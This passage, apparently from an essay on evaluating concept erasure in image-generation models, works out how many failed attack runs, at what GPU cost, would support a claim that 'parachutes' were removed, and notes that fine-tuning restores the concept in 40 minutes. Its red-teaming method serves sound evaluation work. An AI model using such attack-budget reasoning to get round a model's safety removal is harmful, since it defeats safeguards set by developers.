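| Fine-tuning | Restores parachutes after 40 minutes with the same photographs |
| Other images | Recognition of 50 other objects fell by less than two percentage points |

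If a search succeeded in 5% of runs, the chance of 86 failures in a row would be about 1.2%. Across four types of search, the chance of being misled about at least one is at most about 5%. Testing a single type would take only 59 failures to reach the same limit. The full test runs each of the four types 86 times at 24 GPU-hours per run, for a total of 8,256 GPU-hours. That is about 5.5% of the GPU-hours needed to train Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the test uses cheaper hardware.

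The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that each attack is properly configured. Testers should first tune each search on separate trials, then vary the photographs and random numbers between runs. Otherwise, the developer could repeat one badly configured attack 86 times. An outside team with access to the weights should do the testing before their public release.

Three controls would help readers interpret the results. The first is to run the same searches on the model before erasure, which would show that the attacks can produce the concept and the raters can recognize it. The second is to run them on a model that never learned the concept, which would show how much of the result comes from the searches and photographs. A picture recovered from that model would be just as harmful, but even complete erasure could not then meet the claim. The third is to fine-tune an older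 public model on the same photographs, which would show whether the new release gives an attacker anything extra.

The claim covers only the attacks it lists, and a new attack could make it outdated the day after release. Even if the claim holds, the separate entry for fine-tuning matters most for someone determined to generate an image of a parachute. With any one type of search that succeeds in 5% of runs, an attacker would need 59 runs, or 59 days on one graphics card, for a 95% chance of success, while retraining the model would take 40 minutes.
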